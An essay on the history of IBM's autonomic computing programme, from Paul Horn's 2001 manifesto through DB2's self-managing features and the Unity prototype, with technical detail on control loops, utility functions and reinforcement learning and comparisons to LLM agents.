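# What happened to autonomic computing, and what it predicts for agentic AI

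## What IBM promised in 2001 and how a self-managing system was meant to work

Autonomic computing is the name IBM gave in 2001 to a programme for building computer systems that manage themselves under goals that people set. The research field that grew up around it took the same name. Managing a system means doing the work of an operator, whom older sources call a system administrator: installing software, adjusting settings, diagnosing and repairing failures, and keeping intruders out. IBM wanted the systems to do most of that work themselves.

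The ambition has since returned in agentic operations, in which companies give parts of the same work to agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. IBM's programme is the obvious precedent, and judging either effort requires knowing exactly what IBM promised and how it was meant to work.

### The problem Paul Horn named

Paul Horn, then IBM's director of research, made the case in IBM's *Autonomic Computing*, a short manifesto printed in October 2001. The obstacle to further progress, Horn argued, was no longer the speed of hardware. It was complexity. Processors had become 10,000 times more powerful and communication a million times faster, and some operating environments had grown past 30 million lines of code, the work of more than 4,000 programmers. People kept all this running, and Horn expected the supply of people to give out. Horn cited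 estimates that a world with a billion people and millions of businesses online, which might arrive within a decade, would need over 200 million IT workers. That was close to the population of the United States. (The forecast failed.)

The manifesto's main precedent was the telephone. AT&T brought in automatic switching in the 1920s, and a chart in the manifesto compares the number of switchboard operators the American network needed afterwards with the far larger number it would have needed otherwise. The comparison makes the proposal look somewhat more feasible than it was. A telephone switch only has to connect a caller to a number, which engineers could specify completely in advance, but a good part of a computer operator's job is working out why something broke in a way nobody had specified.

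Horn also argued in IBM's manifesto that the systems were outgrowing what people could manage, even with enough skilled staff. Some servers offered hundreds of possible configurations, a company might own thousands of servers, and the right combination could change within minutes or seconds.

In *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (2003), Horn's colleagues Ganek and Corbi attributed about 40 percent of system outages to operator error, which they blamed on the complexity of the systems and the pressure to decide within seconds, not on poor training. They also cited an estimate that companies spent a third to a half of their IT budgets preventing or recovering from crashes. These figures show how much trouble failures caused, but they don't measure how much of it automation would remove. Ganek and Corbi also worked for IBM, which hoped to sell the remedy.

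### March or October?

Sources give two dates for the launch because Horn in effect launched the idea twice. According to Ganek and Corbi, he presented it to the National Academy of Engineering at Harvard on 8 March 2001. A month later, Irving Wladawsky-Berger of IBM's server group announced Project eLiza, which was to put self-managing features into IBM's own servers. The public campaign began that autumn. eWeek's *IBM Pushes Autonomic Computing* (2001), a preview dated 15 October, reported that Horn was due to speak that day at a conference for technology executives in Scottsdale, Arizona, and that the manifesto would follow as part of the same kickoff. A week later, eWeek's *Making a Computer Take Care of Itself* (2001) confirmed that the launch had gone ahead.

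The confusion probably comes from accounts that treat the two occasions as one. The book chapter *Autonomic Attributes and the Grand Challenge* (2004) treats the March speech as the first announcement and describes the manifesto as a printed version of that speech, with as many as 75,000 copies reportedly in circulation. The idea should be dated to March 2001, the server project to April, and the manifesto, with its call to the whole industry, to October.

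### From eight elements to four abilities

The manifesto lists eight elements of an autonomic system. It must keep track of its own components and their limits; configure itself; keep looking for ways to run better; recover from failures; protect itself against attack; monitor its surroundings and adapt to neighbouring systems; use open standards; and anticipate what users need while hiding its complexity from them.

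By January 2003 IBM's writers had settled on a shorter list, which together makes up what the field calls self-management. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, give the fullest definitions:

- Self-configuration: the system sets itself up from policies that state what its owner wants and leave the method to the software. A new component registers itself, and the rest of the system adjusts to its presence.
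- Self-optimization: the system keeps tuning its own settings for speed or cost. Large databases of the time had hundreds of such settings, and few people knew how to tune them.
- Self-healing: the system detects, diagnoses and repairs faults in its hardware and software, which in 2003 could occupy a team of programmers for weeks.
- Self-protection: the system defends itself against attacks and against failures that spread from one component to the next, and acts on early warnings of both.

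Their worked example is an accounting system that upgrades itself. It installs five new software modules, and within minutes its automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. The system immediately reverts to the old version. A diagnostic component then combines the log files with a map of which modules depend on which, and infers which of the three caused the problem. It sends a report to a human developer, who fixes the code, so even in this vision the lasting repair depended on a person.

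The four abilities are elements two to five of the original eight, under shorter names. Ganek and Corbi print all eight and state that future systems will have four fundamental features in order to incorporate them, but give no reason for the choice. Of the other four elements, self-knowledge and awareness of surroundings reappear in the design of the control software, and open standards get a long discussion of their own. But the definition no longer included these four elements, which were the ones that most clearly concerned a system as a whole, made of parts from many suppliers, so a vendor could now claim one of the four abilities for a single product without addressing the system as a whole.

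The eighth element, hidden complexity, met resistance early. *Autonomic Computing*, a 2002 report in Scientific American, describes the unease of David Patterson and others at Berkeley about systems that hide their workings from the people who run them. Patterson preferred the computer of the starship Enterprise, which engineers can open and understand, to HAL 9000, which they can only unplug. His group built an e-mail system with an "undo" feature that let an operator rewind it to before a mistake, fix the mistake and replay what had happened since. The closest IBM came to an answer was an analogy in *The Autonomic Computing Vision* (Telford, 2004), which pointed to cameras, where focus and exposure had become automatic while the photographer's control had grown. The analogy is limited because a photographer can see a bad picture, but an operator may not be able to see a bad decision deep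 inside a server.

### One web server, step by step

All four abilities rely on a control loop. Software that IBM called an autonomic manager watches a component and adjusts it without waiting for a person to give each command. IBM (2003) offered the architecture to the industry as a free blueprint, and researchers came to know its loop as MAPE-K, for monitor, analyze, plan, execute and knowledge. Telford (2004) describes each part in *The Autonomic Computing Architecture*. Monitoring collects details from the component and organizes them into situations that may need attention. Analysis determines whether anything should change. Planning creates or selects a way to make the change, and execution carries it out. All four steps draw on shared knowledge about the system. The manager interacts with the component only through sensors, which supply readings, and effectors, which make changes.

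*Managing Web server performance with AutoTune agents*, by Diao, Hellerstein and colleagues, describes a working example of the loop from IBM's laboratory, a controller for Apache, then the most popular web server. The paper does not label the controller's parts with IBM's letters, but the parts correspond to them.

Apache answers visitors through a pool of worker processes, each of which handles one connection at a time. The MaxClients setting caps the number of workers, and KeepAlive sets how many seconds a worker will hold an idle connection open. Raising MaxClients increases processor and memory use, while raising KeepAlive leaves more workers waiting and so reduces the load on the processor. An administrator who wants the processor at 50 percent and memory at 60 percent has to find the right pair of values by trial and error. When the researchers tried this by hand, they needed several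 attempts to arrive at 400 workers and 10 seconds. Traffic then increased, and processor and memory use drifted from their targets again.

With the controller in place, the person supplies only the goal, those two percentages. The rest goes as follows.

*Knowledge.* Before going live, the software varies both settings in a wave pattern under a sample load and records what happens. From this it estimates a simple model:

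x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k)

Here x(k) is the pair of readings (processor and memory use) at step k, and u(k) is the pair of settings. A and B are two-by-two tables of numbers that show how strongly each reading depends on the previous readings and on the settings.

In the *monitor* stage, the sensors report processor and memory use every five seconds. Suppose the server now receives a surge of requests for pages it must generate anew each time. Processor use jumps, and memory use rises a little.

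In the *analyze* step, the controller subtracts the readings from the goal to get a pair of errors, e(k). A large error means something has to change.

*Plan.* It computes new settings from the current error and from the sum of all earlier errors:

u(k) = K_P·e(k) + K_I·[e(1) + … + e(k−1)]

The first term reacts quickly, and the second removes any small gap that persists. The software calculates K_P and K_I from the model in advance by minimizing a function that penalizes both errors and large settings.

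*Execute.* The effectors write the new values of KeepAlive and MaxClients into the running server. Apache normally read these settings only at start-up, so the researchers first had to modify its code.

Diao and colleagues tried the controller on a test bed with artificial traffic. It raised KeepAlive and temporarily changed MaxClients, and both readings were back on target after 20 rounds, or about 100 seconds, without anyone touching the server. The researchers acknowledged that an administrator still had to choose sensible targets. They controlled processor and memory use because these are easy to measure on the server, although a site's owner cares about how long visitors wait. The controller could adjust only two settings, and it would have kept adjusting them even if a programming error had caused the overload.

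*A survey of Autonomic Computing* (Huebscher and McCann, 2008) distinguishes three ways people could express goals: rules, targets and utility functions. A rule specifies an action for a given event, such as adding a web server when response times exceed two seconds and spare machines are available. A target specifies only the result, such as a response time under two seconds, and the manager works out how to achieve it. A utility function gives every possible state a number for how desirable it is, so the manager can pick the least bad state when it cannot meet every target.

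### Levels of maturity

IBM expected customers to hand over control in stages. Ganek and Corbi laid out five levels, which IBM's presentations and the trade press repeated for years.

| Level | What the system does | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Each component runs separately | Set up, watch and replace each component by hand |
| 2. Managed | Tools gather data onto a few consoles | Analyze the data and act |
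| 3. Predictive | Correlates data and recommends actions | Approve and start the actions |
| 4. Adaptive | Takes the actions itself | Check performance against agreed service levels |
| 5. Autonomic | Runs all components by business policy | Set and change the business objectives |

The important change comes between levels 3 and 4, when the system begins to act without asking for approval. Ganek and Corbi wrote that this step depended on better technology and on people becoming comfortable with the system's advice. Kephart and Chess described the same path, from collecting information to advising to acting, and also tied it to growing faith in the technology. Neither paper offers a test for when that faith is justified. Level 5 differs in kind because the system must translate a business aim into technical settings across every component. In Nextgov's summary for government readers, *IBM's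 autonomic goals* (2004), an organization's best practices become the policy that directs the machines. In April 2004 most customers were still far from this. Telford placed them at the stage of setting parameters by hand and writing scripts.

### Many managers, bargaining

A loop around a single server was only the building block. Kephart and Chess imagined very large numbers of managed components, from disk drives to whole businesses, each with its own manager and goals. Much of a system's self-management would come from interactions between these components, as the order of an ant colony comes from interactions between ants.

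These dealings were meant to resemble commerce. A manager that needs storage looks up suppliers in a directory, judges how reliable they are and negotiates. The simplest negotiation is first come, first served. In others, the supplier posts a price, or the two sides trade offers over price, quality and priority, perhaps with a third party running an auction. Once they agree, both set aside resources and monitor the deal. If one side breaks it, the other can demand a penalty, renegotiate or end the agreement. A manager may also refuse a request that conflicts with its goals, which ordinary software components do not do. One attraction of the scheme is that a manager can replace a failing supplier without diagnosing what went wrong.

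The two researchers acknowledged that much of this did not exist. They wrote that efforts to standardize the wording of agreements were under way, but that mechanisms for negotiating and enforcing them were lacking. Meanwhile, IBM's architects drew up a less ambitious design. In Telford's slides, "orchestrating" managers take business goals from above and pass narrower goals to the managers below them, which operate the effectors. This chain of command needs far less bargaining, but it still requires every component, whoever made it, to accept orders in a common format.

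In either design, people's only job was to set the goals. Kephart and Chess thought this would greatly reduce human error but magnify the consequences of any error that remained, because a mistaken goal would spread through thousands of automatic decisions and be very hard to trace.

### What would have counted as success

Horn was clear that partial success would not be enough. The programme had two tracks, individual components and entire enterprise systems, and IBM's manifesto states that without shared information and overall regulation the goal "will not really be reached". In Horn's example, self-managing storage would be an improvement but would bring little overall benefit if the systems that use the stored data became nearly impossible to manage. The manifesto also states that the solution cannot, by definition, be proprietary. Its only figure comes from an illustration of a future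 company that rents out computing like a utility, where "over 95 percent" of system administration runs automatically and administrators handle only exceptional cases. Horn proposed that the best measure of success would be customers thinking about their computers about as often as they think about their heartbeat.

The heartbeat is no use as a measurement, and the 95 percent belongs to a scenario, not a commitment. Taken with IBM's fifth level, however, the documents do support a usable test. A system would have kept the promise of 2001 if it met four conditions together:

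- It configures, optimizes, heals and protects itself, all four.
- It does so across the whole system, including components from different vendors.
- It acts without a person approving each step.
- People set goals and policies and deal with rare exceptions, and routine operation needs nothing else from them.

Not everyone in the field held to this demanding standard. Kephart and Chess expected less automated versions to be extremely valuable long before the hard problems were solved. Huebscher and McCann observed that by 2008 researchers were increasingly calling a system autonomic if it showed more than one of the four abilities. So a product can count as autonomic in the later literature but fall well short of what Horn asked for.

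### The LLM agent and its loop

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. An LLM agent is such a model inside a program that lets it use tools. The program gives the model a goal in ordinary language and a description of the available tools, which for an operator's work might read logs, query measurements, run commands or change settings. The model writes out its reasoning and a request to use one tool. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit. The cycle resembles MAPE-K, with reading results corresponding to monitoring, reasoning to analysis and planning, and the tool call to execution. The two are alike because both descend from an older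 picture of an intelligent agent. Huebscher and McCann thought IBM's loop was probably inspired by Russell and Norvig's textbook model, in which an agent perceives through sensors and chooses actions based on what it perceives.

The largest difference is in the K, the manager's knowledge. IBM (2004) explained in a lecture that before an autonomic manager could start work, someone had to create knowledge of the symptoms and their treatable causes, describe the component's sensors and effectors, write the policies and load all of it into the manager. An LLM agent has broad knowledge from its training, can read documentation and logs that nobody prepared for it, and takes its goal in the "plainspeak" that Horn wanted for customers in 2001. But it is less predictable. Control theory guarantees that the Apache controller will settle if the server behaves roughly as the model assumes, and the controller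 can change only two settings within fixed ranges. An LLM agent has no equation linking its actions to their effects, and it may act differently when given the same readings twice. Its permitted scope, the set of changes it is allowed to make, depends on the tools and access rights people give it.

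## What was built by 2011 and what was not: products, publications and retrospectives

IBM backed its 2001 appeal with staff and money, running autonomic computing both as a product programme and as a campaign to found an academic field. IBM's Jeff Kephart, who co-wrote the 2003 vision paper, reviewed both efforts in a June 2011 keynote, *Autonomic Computing: The First Decade*. IBM had set up an autonomic computing group under Alan Ganek in its systems management division and, in 2002, a research department of about 20 people. About 100 researchers across the company worked on the subject.

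Kephart also chaired an advisory board of eight academics and five industry experts. Part of its mission was to "endorse and legitimize autonomic computing". To win over universities, it advised publishing a prominent manifesto, describing the problem to leading professors in their own terms, and showing that the interest was not just "IBM hype". IBM supported about 100 faculty-years of work through awards and equipment grants and helped start an annual conference in 2004. By late 2006, more than 30 universities taught some of the material. The board also criticized IBM's own research. It asked for system prototypes and more work on self-healing, self-protection and human interaction, and in 2011 Kephart listed much the same things as still missing.

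### Five hundred features

IBM's product claims are harder to assess. *Vendors Revive 'Autonomic' Debate* (Singer, 2005) reported that IBM counted more than 475 autonomic features in more than 75 products in April 2005. In a November 2007 press release, IBM (2007) claimed over 500 features in more than 100 products and services, after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on research and development. These figures are rounded, but they suggest that the label was spreading to more products much faster than IBM was adding features.

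Some of that spread was relabelling. Preimesberger (2007) reported in *IBM Revs Up Autonomic Computing for Data Centers* that IBM was rebranding selected existing software, mostly from its Tivoli management division, as autonomic. The features did help some customers. Network Solutions, an internet services company, told IBM that it could now install software updates in 80 percent less time. It had also used Tivoli when moving over 450 servers to another data centre, and saved more than $1 million. IBM chose the example, but there is no reason to doubt it. People still carried out the migration, though with better tools, so it does not show a data centre running itself.

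### DB2, the showcase

The best-documented product is DB2, IBM's database software. *A DB2 That Manages Itself?* (Lohman, 2004) dates the first prototype to 1998 and the project to early 2000, before Paul Horn made the wider idea public in 2001. Lohman, one of the project's leaders, recalls that it was first called SMART and that the company-wide initiative came later. Because the project began before the 2001 campaign, DB2 is evidence of what the approach could do but not of the campaign's effects.

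The project grew out of that prototype, the Index Advisor, which shipped in 1999. A database index works like the index of a book: it finds rows without a search through the whole table, but it takes up disk space and slows down updates. Administrators chose indexes by trial and error. The advisor instead used DB2's optimizer, the component that estimates the cost of different ways to answer a query and picks the cheapest. Given a typical set of queries, it worked like this:

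1. For each query Q, the optimizer estimates the cost with the existing indexes, E(Q).
2. It estimates the cost again, this time free to use indexes that do not exist yet. This gives U(Q).
3. The benefit is B(Q) = E(Q) − U(Q). The advisor credits this benefit to every index the query used, and adds up the credits of each index I to get B(I).
4. It divides B(I) by the size of the index in bytes, C(I), ranks the indexes by the result, and accepts them from the top until the disk budget runs out.

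This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most value into a limited space. The ranking would give the best possible answer if one could build a fraction of an index, but one can't. Also, when a query uses two indexes, the advisor credits the full benefit to each. For both reasons, it finishes by swapping small groups of accepted and rejected indexes in search of a better set, then makes a recommendation. Lohman called complete automation the longer-term goal, but for now the database administrator (DBA) "retains ultimate decision power".

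DB2 had almost 150 configuration parameters, and changing one meant stopping the database. In 2002 IBM made many of them adjustable while DB2 was running. It also improved the Configuration Advisor, which set about 36 parameters based on the answers to seven questions, such as how much memory to give the database and whether fast queries mattered more than fast recovery. The advisor used rules drawn from equations that IBM's performance experts had worked out.

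Automated statistics, which followed in the release code-named Stinger, came closer to a real control loop. The optimizer estimates how many rows each step of a query will produce, normally by assuming that columns are unrelated. Lohman's example is a search for cars whose make is Honda and whose model is Accord. Suppose a tenth of the cars are Hondas and one in 50 is an Accord. Multiplying the two fractions gives one car in 500, but every Accord is a Honda, so the right answer is one in 50. Such an error can make the optimizer choose a very slow plan. DB2's learning optimizer, LEO, counted the rows that each step actually produced, compared them with the estimate, and stored a correction for later queries. It also selected which columns the statistics collector should measure together. The collector ran in the background and slowed down when the database was busy.

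In 2006 IBM added a memory manager that moved memory between competing uses as often as 60 times an hour. By then no one had to approve each change. Vialpando (2011), in *DB2 and Oracle*, reports a benchmark in which an untuned DB2 handled 16,713 transactions a minute. It handled between 63,000 and 64,000 after tuning by either a human expert or the memory manager. Vialpando worked in IBM's technical sales, and a benchmark is an easy test for this sort of software. IBM's own developers had warned that benchmarks are static and well behaved, unlike production systems.

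That warning comes from *Making DB2 Products Self-Managing*, by Lightstone, Lohman and colleagues, a frank account of how customers received the self-managing features. In late 2005 and early 2006, IBM consulted several hundred people inside and outside the company about the features then on sale. Customers used features that were on by default 20 times as often as those they had to invoke, but most were off by default. The average user did not know the features existed, while expert users knew about them but needed them least, except for continuous chores that people find hard to keep up with. Several customers asked to see what the automatic components were deciding and why.

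Lightstone and colleagues drew lessons from this that limited what DB2 could do on its own. Every automatic feature needed an off switch, because some managers would refuse to buy a feature they could not turn off. DB2 should also never undo an administrator's deliberate choice, partly because people can observe the whole system, while "any single component within a system cannot do so". Later versions kept to narrow limits. In Vialpando's 2011 description, DB2 decided which maintenance jobs to run, but only during hours people had set aside, and it could use no more than 7 percent of resources.

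This was useful engineering, and within a database it came close to the self-configuration and self-optimization Horn had asked for. Self-healing was less advanced. DB2's Health Center raised alerts, suggested remedies, and took corrective action if someone requested it. Part of the difficulty was retrofitting, as Lightstone and colleagues found that adding autonomic features to an existing product was significantly harder than designing a new one around them.

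### Nobody owned the whole system

A company's website might run on HP servers, an Oracle database and IBM middleware. For one piece of management software to run all of it, the suppliers would have had to agree on common formats for reports and commands, and each had reason not to. Self-tuning features gave customers a reason to choose one supplier's product over another's, and Lohman called DB2's autonomic features "a major DB2 differentiator". A product that accepts commands from a rival's management software is also easier to replace.

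In April 2002, months after the manifesto, IBM brought 140 researchers and vendor representatives to its Almaden laboratory in California to build support for autonomic computing. According to eWeek's *Data Centers Not Ready to Heal Themselves* (2002), IBM could not yet say which standards bodies it would use and had named no partners. HP was about to ship the second version of its Utility Data Center. It said it would probably not publish the interfaces until later that year, and it saw an advantage in being the only vendor with such a product on sale. James Cassell, an analyst at Dataquest, told eWeek that vendors had some of the self-managing parts but not the management layer above them. HP later marketed its work as the Adaptive Enterprise, Microsoft had a Dynamic Systems Initiative, and Sun had N1.

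Standards arrived slowly. The main one, Web Services Distributed Management, was first approved in March 2005, according to *Practical Autonomic Computing* (2006), a white paper Enterprise Management Associates wrote for IBM. It specified how components should communicate with the software managing them, and the first developer tools based on it appeared that November. A committee to standardize software installation formed only in May 2005. Enterprise Management Associates had good reason to be encouraging, but they wrote that rivals' programmes for their own platforms did not solve the larger problem, which came from mixing platforms. The same year, Lightstone and colleagues repeated Andrew Tanenbaum's old joke about having so many standards to choose from.

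By November 2007 IBM was working with other companies on two further projects, one to make management tools compatible and one to let vendors' configuration databases share information. According to InternetNews' *IBM Beefs Up Autonomic Computing Portfolio*, Ric Telford, by then IBM's vice president for autonomic computing, was still predicting that standards and cooperation between vendors would soon bring the technology into the mainstream. Six years in, the shared interfaces were still being developed, and someone would still have had to build the layer that used them.

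### How the name faded

Rivals never took up IBM's term. In 2007 InternetNews described IBM as "with few exceptions" the lone champion of the market, and Telford told eWeek that, as far as IBM knew, no other company called the technology autonomic. Customers had also begun to tire of the label. In 2005 Lohman told Singer of a fear that customers who had heard the same talk four years earlier would respond to a presentation by asking, "Where is your solution?"

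IBM seems never to have announced an end to the programme, but the best evidence suggests that it ended in 2008. Telford began working on cloud computing that year and was IBM's vice president of cloud services by August 2010, when *Thought Leaders In Cloud Computing* (Mitra, Chacin and Mallik, 2010) published an interview about this work. In November 2008 IBM's chief executive, Sam Palmisano, launched Smarter Planet, a campaign to put sensors and analysis into power grids, traffic and hospitals. *The Smarter Planet*, a 2014 paper by the IBM architects Maymir-Ducharme and Angelelli, calls autonomic computing the technical predecessor of that campaign. It adds that autonomic computing "is not a product" but a vision that companies can implement to different degrees, which is a looser standard than IBM's 2001 manifesto had set.

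IBM stopped promoting autonomic computing as a company-wide programme around 2008, but kept using the word "autonomic" for individual tools for at least another ten years. Vialpando's DB2 sales slides of September 2011 have it in their title, and IBM's manual for DB2 version 9.7 describes an "autonomic computing environment" with all four of the old abilities. IBM's *Automatic features*, a page from the version 11.1 manual, describes much the same functions in plainer terms, with some on by default and others that must be enabled. IBM also had a mainframe product called Db2 Autonomics Director, which automatically detects storage and performance problems, according to IBM's *Autonomics Director for Db2 for z/OS V1.6 documentation* (2018).

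### Eight thousand papers

The academic campaign did better. In the 2011 keynote, Kephart counted over 8,000 papers on autonomic computing, more than 200 patents with another 100 under evaluation, and nearly 200 conferences or workshops that invited papers on it. But many of the papers were rarely cited. Even among the thousand or so most-cited, half had 11 citations or fewer.

Kephart sorted that sample by topic, using categories from the 2003 vision paper, and found that research on how people interact with autonomic systems had never been common and "became extinct in 2006". The sample may understate later work, because it favours older papers, which have had more time to gather citations, and includes only work filed under autonomic computing. Researchers were still studying system administrators in 2010, at a separate conference. But this separation was a problem, because the researchers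 designing self-managing systems had largely stopped studying the people who would have to set the systems' goals.

Work on benchmarks had mostly stalled after a promising start. David Patterson of Berkeley had warned that benchmarks drive innovation and that nearly all of them measure performance. Researchers could use existing speed tests to show an improvement in self-optimization, but there was no accepted score for healing faults, resisting attacks or configuring a system well. Kephart thought events had proved Patterson right and called for more work on all three. Kephart also admitted that the field had produced few system-level prototypes combining several of the four abilities, though IBM's definition of an autonomic system had required all of them.

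### Three verdicts

Kephart still concluded that autonomic computing was "alive and well". In *Fulfilling the Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2010), Dobson, Sterritt and colleagues acknowledged many impressive achievements but judged the original vision unfulfilled, and called for a more comprehensive approach to engineering whole systems. Later that year, in *System Administrators in the Wild!*, IBM's Eben Haber told a conference of system administrators that after nine years the company was not selling any "autonomic systems", though many aspects of its hardware and software had improved.

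These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Kephart was judging a research community, Dobson and colleagues a vision, and Haber a product catalogue. IBM could truthfully advertise 500 autonomic features, but together they did not form an autonomic system. The two harsher verdicts are right when measured against what Horn asked for in 2001. DB2 could act on some matters without approval, but it was only one component, and no product on sale managed a mixed data centre according to business goals.

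Haber offered two explanations. First, automation had improved every year, but systems had also grown more complicated, so it had "only just kept pace". Second, a company's aims do not exist in machine-readable form, and even well-written IT policies contain terms that someone has to interpret or negotiate with users. Haber therefore called autonomic computing "AI-complete", meaning as hard as artificial intelligence itself, and expected it only once machines could truly understand human language. Lightstone and colleagues had similarly expected hand-written policies to last for more than another decade.

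Of the explanations from the period, this one gives the most reason for optimism about LLM agents, because they can read policies written for people. But it doesn't account for disputes over what a policy should mean. If two departments disagree, an agent that understands the policy perfectly still has no authority to decide between them.

### The labour crisis that did not come

Horn forecast a billion internet users and a need for over 200 million IT workers. The number of users passed a billion in about 2005, but the need for that many workers did not arise.

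Skilled staff did remain scarce. InformationWeek's *IBM Launches 'Next Wave' Of Autonomic Computing* reported in November 2007 on a Symantec survey of about 800 large companies. More than half considered their data centres understaffed, 86 percent had trouble finding qualified applicants, and about half had missed some of their internal service targets in the previous two years. Symantec sold data centre software and the answers are managers' opinions, but they fit Haber's estimate that people accounted for over 70 percent of the cost of owning a system. Companies were spending heavily on staff and sometimes struggling, but the shortage did not stop them from growing.

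Haber's remark about automation keeping pace partly explains this. Horn's figure was based on the assumption that the need for staff would grow with the number of users and businesses online. Ordinary scripts, better management tools and features like DB2's let each administrator look after more machines. These fell far short of self-management, but they were enough to make the forecast wrong. Consolidation through virtualization also helped, because one physical machine could do the work of several. That left fewer machines to install and repair, though someone still had to maintain the software on each virtual server.

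The cloud went further by changing who did the work. Haber had looked for a precedent in the flight engineer, the third member of an airliner's crew until newer aircraft automated the job in the 1980s. Haber doubted that the precedent applied, because aircraft of one model are nearly identical and change slowly, while corporate systems differ between companies and change constantly. Cloud providers could remove much of that variety. In the keynote, Kephart observed that Google, Amazon and Facebook could "get away with highly standardized and homogeneous environments", and that outsourcing to the cloud left fewer companies managing their own IT.

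The cloud came too late to explain why there was no crisis in the first seven years. IBM formulated its cloud strategy only in 2008, and Telford recalled that a year later people were still using the word "cloud" for all sorts of things. The cloud also did not remove the need for self-management. Kephart thought it might put a greater burden on the providers, whose outages were more embarrassing and more costly. But a provider that buys uniform machines and writes its own management software does not have to wait for its rivals to agree on an interface.

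## Prototypes and theory: the technical limits researchers met

Rival vendors' reluctance to share interfaces helps explain why nobody sold a system that managed a mixed data centre, but IBM's own researchers also stopped well short of one, even though they controlled every component in their laboratory. Their prototypes worked, sometimes very well, but only on a narrow set of tasks, and the researchers were fairly candid in their papers about what the prototypes didn't cover.

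### From a goal to a setting

The owner of a website cares about how long customers wait, but the software can only change things like the number of servers or the size of a buffer. IBM's researchers connected the two through utility functions, which score every possible state. Kephart (2011), in *The Utility of Utility*, set out the method in four steps:

1. Elicit a utility function U(S) from people. S stands for the attributes of the service they care about, such as response time.
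2. Model how those attributes depend on the controls C, which the software can set, and on the observations O, which it can only measure, such as the rate at which requests arrive. The result is a function S(C; O).
3. Substitute the model into the utility function: U′(C; O) = U(S(C; O)). A preference about waiting times has now become a preference about settings.
4. Choose the controls that give the highest utility under current conditions: C*(O) = argmax U′(C; O), taken over all possible C. When O changes, choose again.

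The last two steps are calculation, sometimes a lot of it. The first two require knowledge about people and machines, and much of the trouble started with obtaining that knowledge.

### Unity, a data centre in miniature

*Unity*, by Chess, Segal and colleagues, introduced the prototype data centre on which IBM tested these ideas. The data centre ran several applications on a shared pool of servers. It split the four steps between an application manager for each application and a single resource arbiter, which divided the servers among the applications.

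Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues, in *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems*, give the mathematics. An application manager holds the utility function and the performance model for its own application. For every number of servers R that it might receive, it computes the best utility it could reach under the demand D′ that it forecasts:

Û(R) = max U(S(C, R, D′), D′), taken over all possible C

The manager sends the arbiter only these values. The arbiter then divides the available servers among the applications to get the highest total value. Because the arbiter needs no information about how any application works, engineers can add a new application without changing the arbiter. Managers adjust their own settings within seconds, but the arbiter takes minutes to move servers, because a server has to finish its old work and may need different software before it can start the new work.

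In the published experiment, two applications shared three servers. One simulated an online share-trading site, which earned close to 1,000 points when responses took well under 30 milliseconds and close to nothing when they took much longer. The other was a batch job, a long calculation with no customers waiting, worth 200, 300 or 350 points with one, two or three servers. The trading site needed only one server at first, and the arbiter gave it a second when demand rose. Demand then climbed so far that even three servers could not make the site fast enough to earn any points, so the arbiter gave all three to the batch job. After the peak, the arbiter returned all three to the trading site. Near the end of the run, the researchers relaxed the response-time goal to around 40 milliseconds, and the trading site's manager calculated that it needed fewer servers.

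The run lasted less than ten minutes, but the method worked as designed, including when the goal changed. It also left a trading site without servers at its busiest moment. This was correct under the utility function, which valued a slow trade no more than no trade, but I doubt many owners would have accepted it. In later experiments, the researchers required every trading application to keep at least one server.

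*A Multi-Agent Systems Approach to Autonomic Computing* (Tesauro, Chess and colleagues, 2004) describes how Unity was also designed to configure and heal itself. A new component started with little more than its role and the address of a registry, where it looked up the other components it needed. If a copy of the policy repository (the store of the owner's goals) stopped responding, a monitoring component alerted the arbiter, which started a replacement on a different machine. Only the repository could heal this way, and a break in the network could make the scheme fail. The team showed that the approach was feasible on a small scale and left scaling it up to future work.

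### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented. Applications A and B share four servers, and each must get at least one. The arbiter has accurate values for A, but B's values come from a model that is somewhat wrong.

| Servers for A and B | A's utility | B's utility, modelled | Total, modelled | B's utility, true | Total, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 110 | 160 |
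| 2 and 2 | 80 | 75 | 155 | 60 | 140 |
| 3 and 1 | 90 | 40 | 130 | 40 | 130 |

The arbiter gives each application two servers and expects 155. It gets 140, when 160 was available.

This mistake is easy to discover because B delivers 60 instead of the predicted 75. Software that corrects its model will try one and three next. But if B's true values were 40, 75 and 110, two servers each would deliver exactly the predicted 155, and the software could not tell from its measurements that a better split existed. It could find that split only by trying an allocation that its model predicts will be worse.

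A third possibility is that the model is fine and B's owner gave the wrong values. More measurement won't help, because the software measures response times, not the owner's satisfaction.

### Building an accurate model

Before the first Unity experiment, Walsh and colleagues measured the trading site's response time at several levels of demand with one, two and three servers. They spent 15 minutes on each point and estimated the values in between by linear interpolation. They acknowledged that such tables of response times would be infeasible for more complex systems.

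Queuing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, offers formulas instead. Tesauro, Jong and colleagues (2006), in *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomic Resource Allocation*, used one of the simplest:

T = 1 / (μ − λ/n)

T is the average response time, μ is the number of requests one server can complete per second, λ is the number that arrive per second, and n is the number of servers. A request to their trading site took about 8.3 milliseconds to process, so μ was about 120. With 200 requests arriving per second, the formula gives roughly 50 milliseconds on two servers and 19 on three. But it becomes very sensitive to errors in its inputs as servers approach their limit. If μ were really 110, two servers would take 100 milliseconds, so an error of about 8 percent in one input doubles the answer. The formula also assumes that the queue has settled down, which isn't true just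 after a server has moved.

The main alternative was reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns which actions pay off. It needs no formula for how the system behaves. Tesauro, Das and colleagues (2005), in *Utility-Function-Driven Resource Allocation in Autonomic Systems*, first let it learn on the running prototype. They used a table of 650 cells, one for each combination of 130 demand levels and five possible numbers of servers. Each cell held an estimate Q of the long-run value of that number of servers at that level of demand. After every decision, the software corrected one estimate:

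ΔQ(s, a) = α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the level of demand, a is the number of servers, r is the reward just received, and s′ and a′ are the demand and servers at the next step. The team set γ, a constant that makes later rewards count for less, at 0.5, and α controls the size of the correction. The software chose one allocation in ten at random, so it also tried options that looked inferior. This is how it could find the hidden 160 in the toy example.

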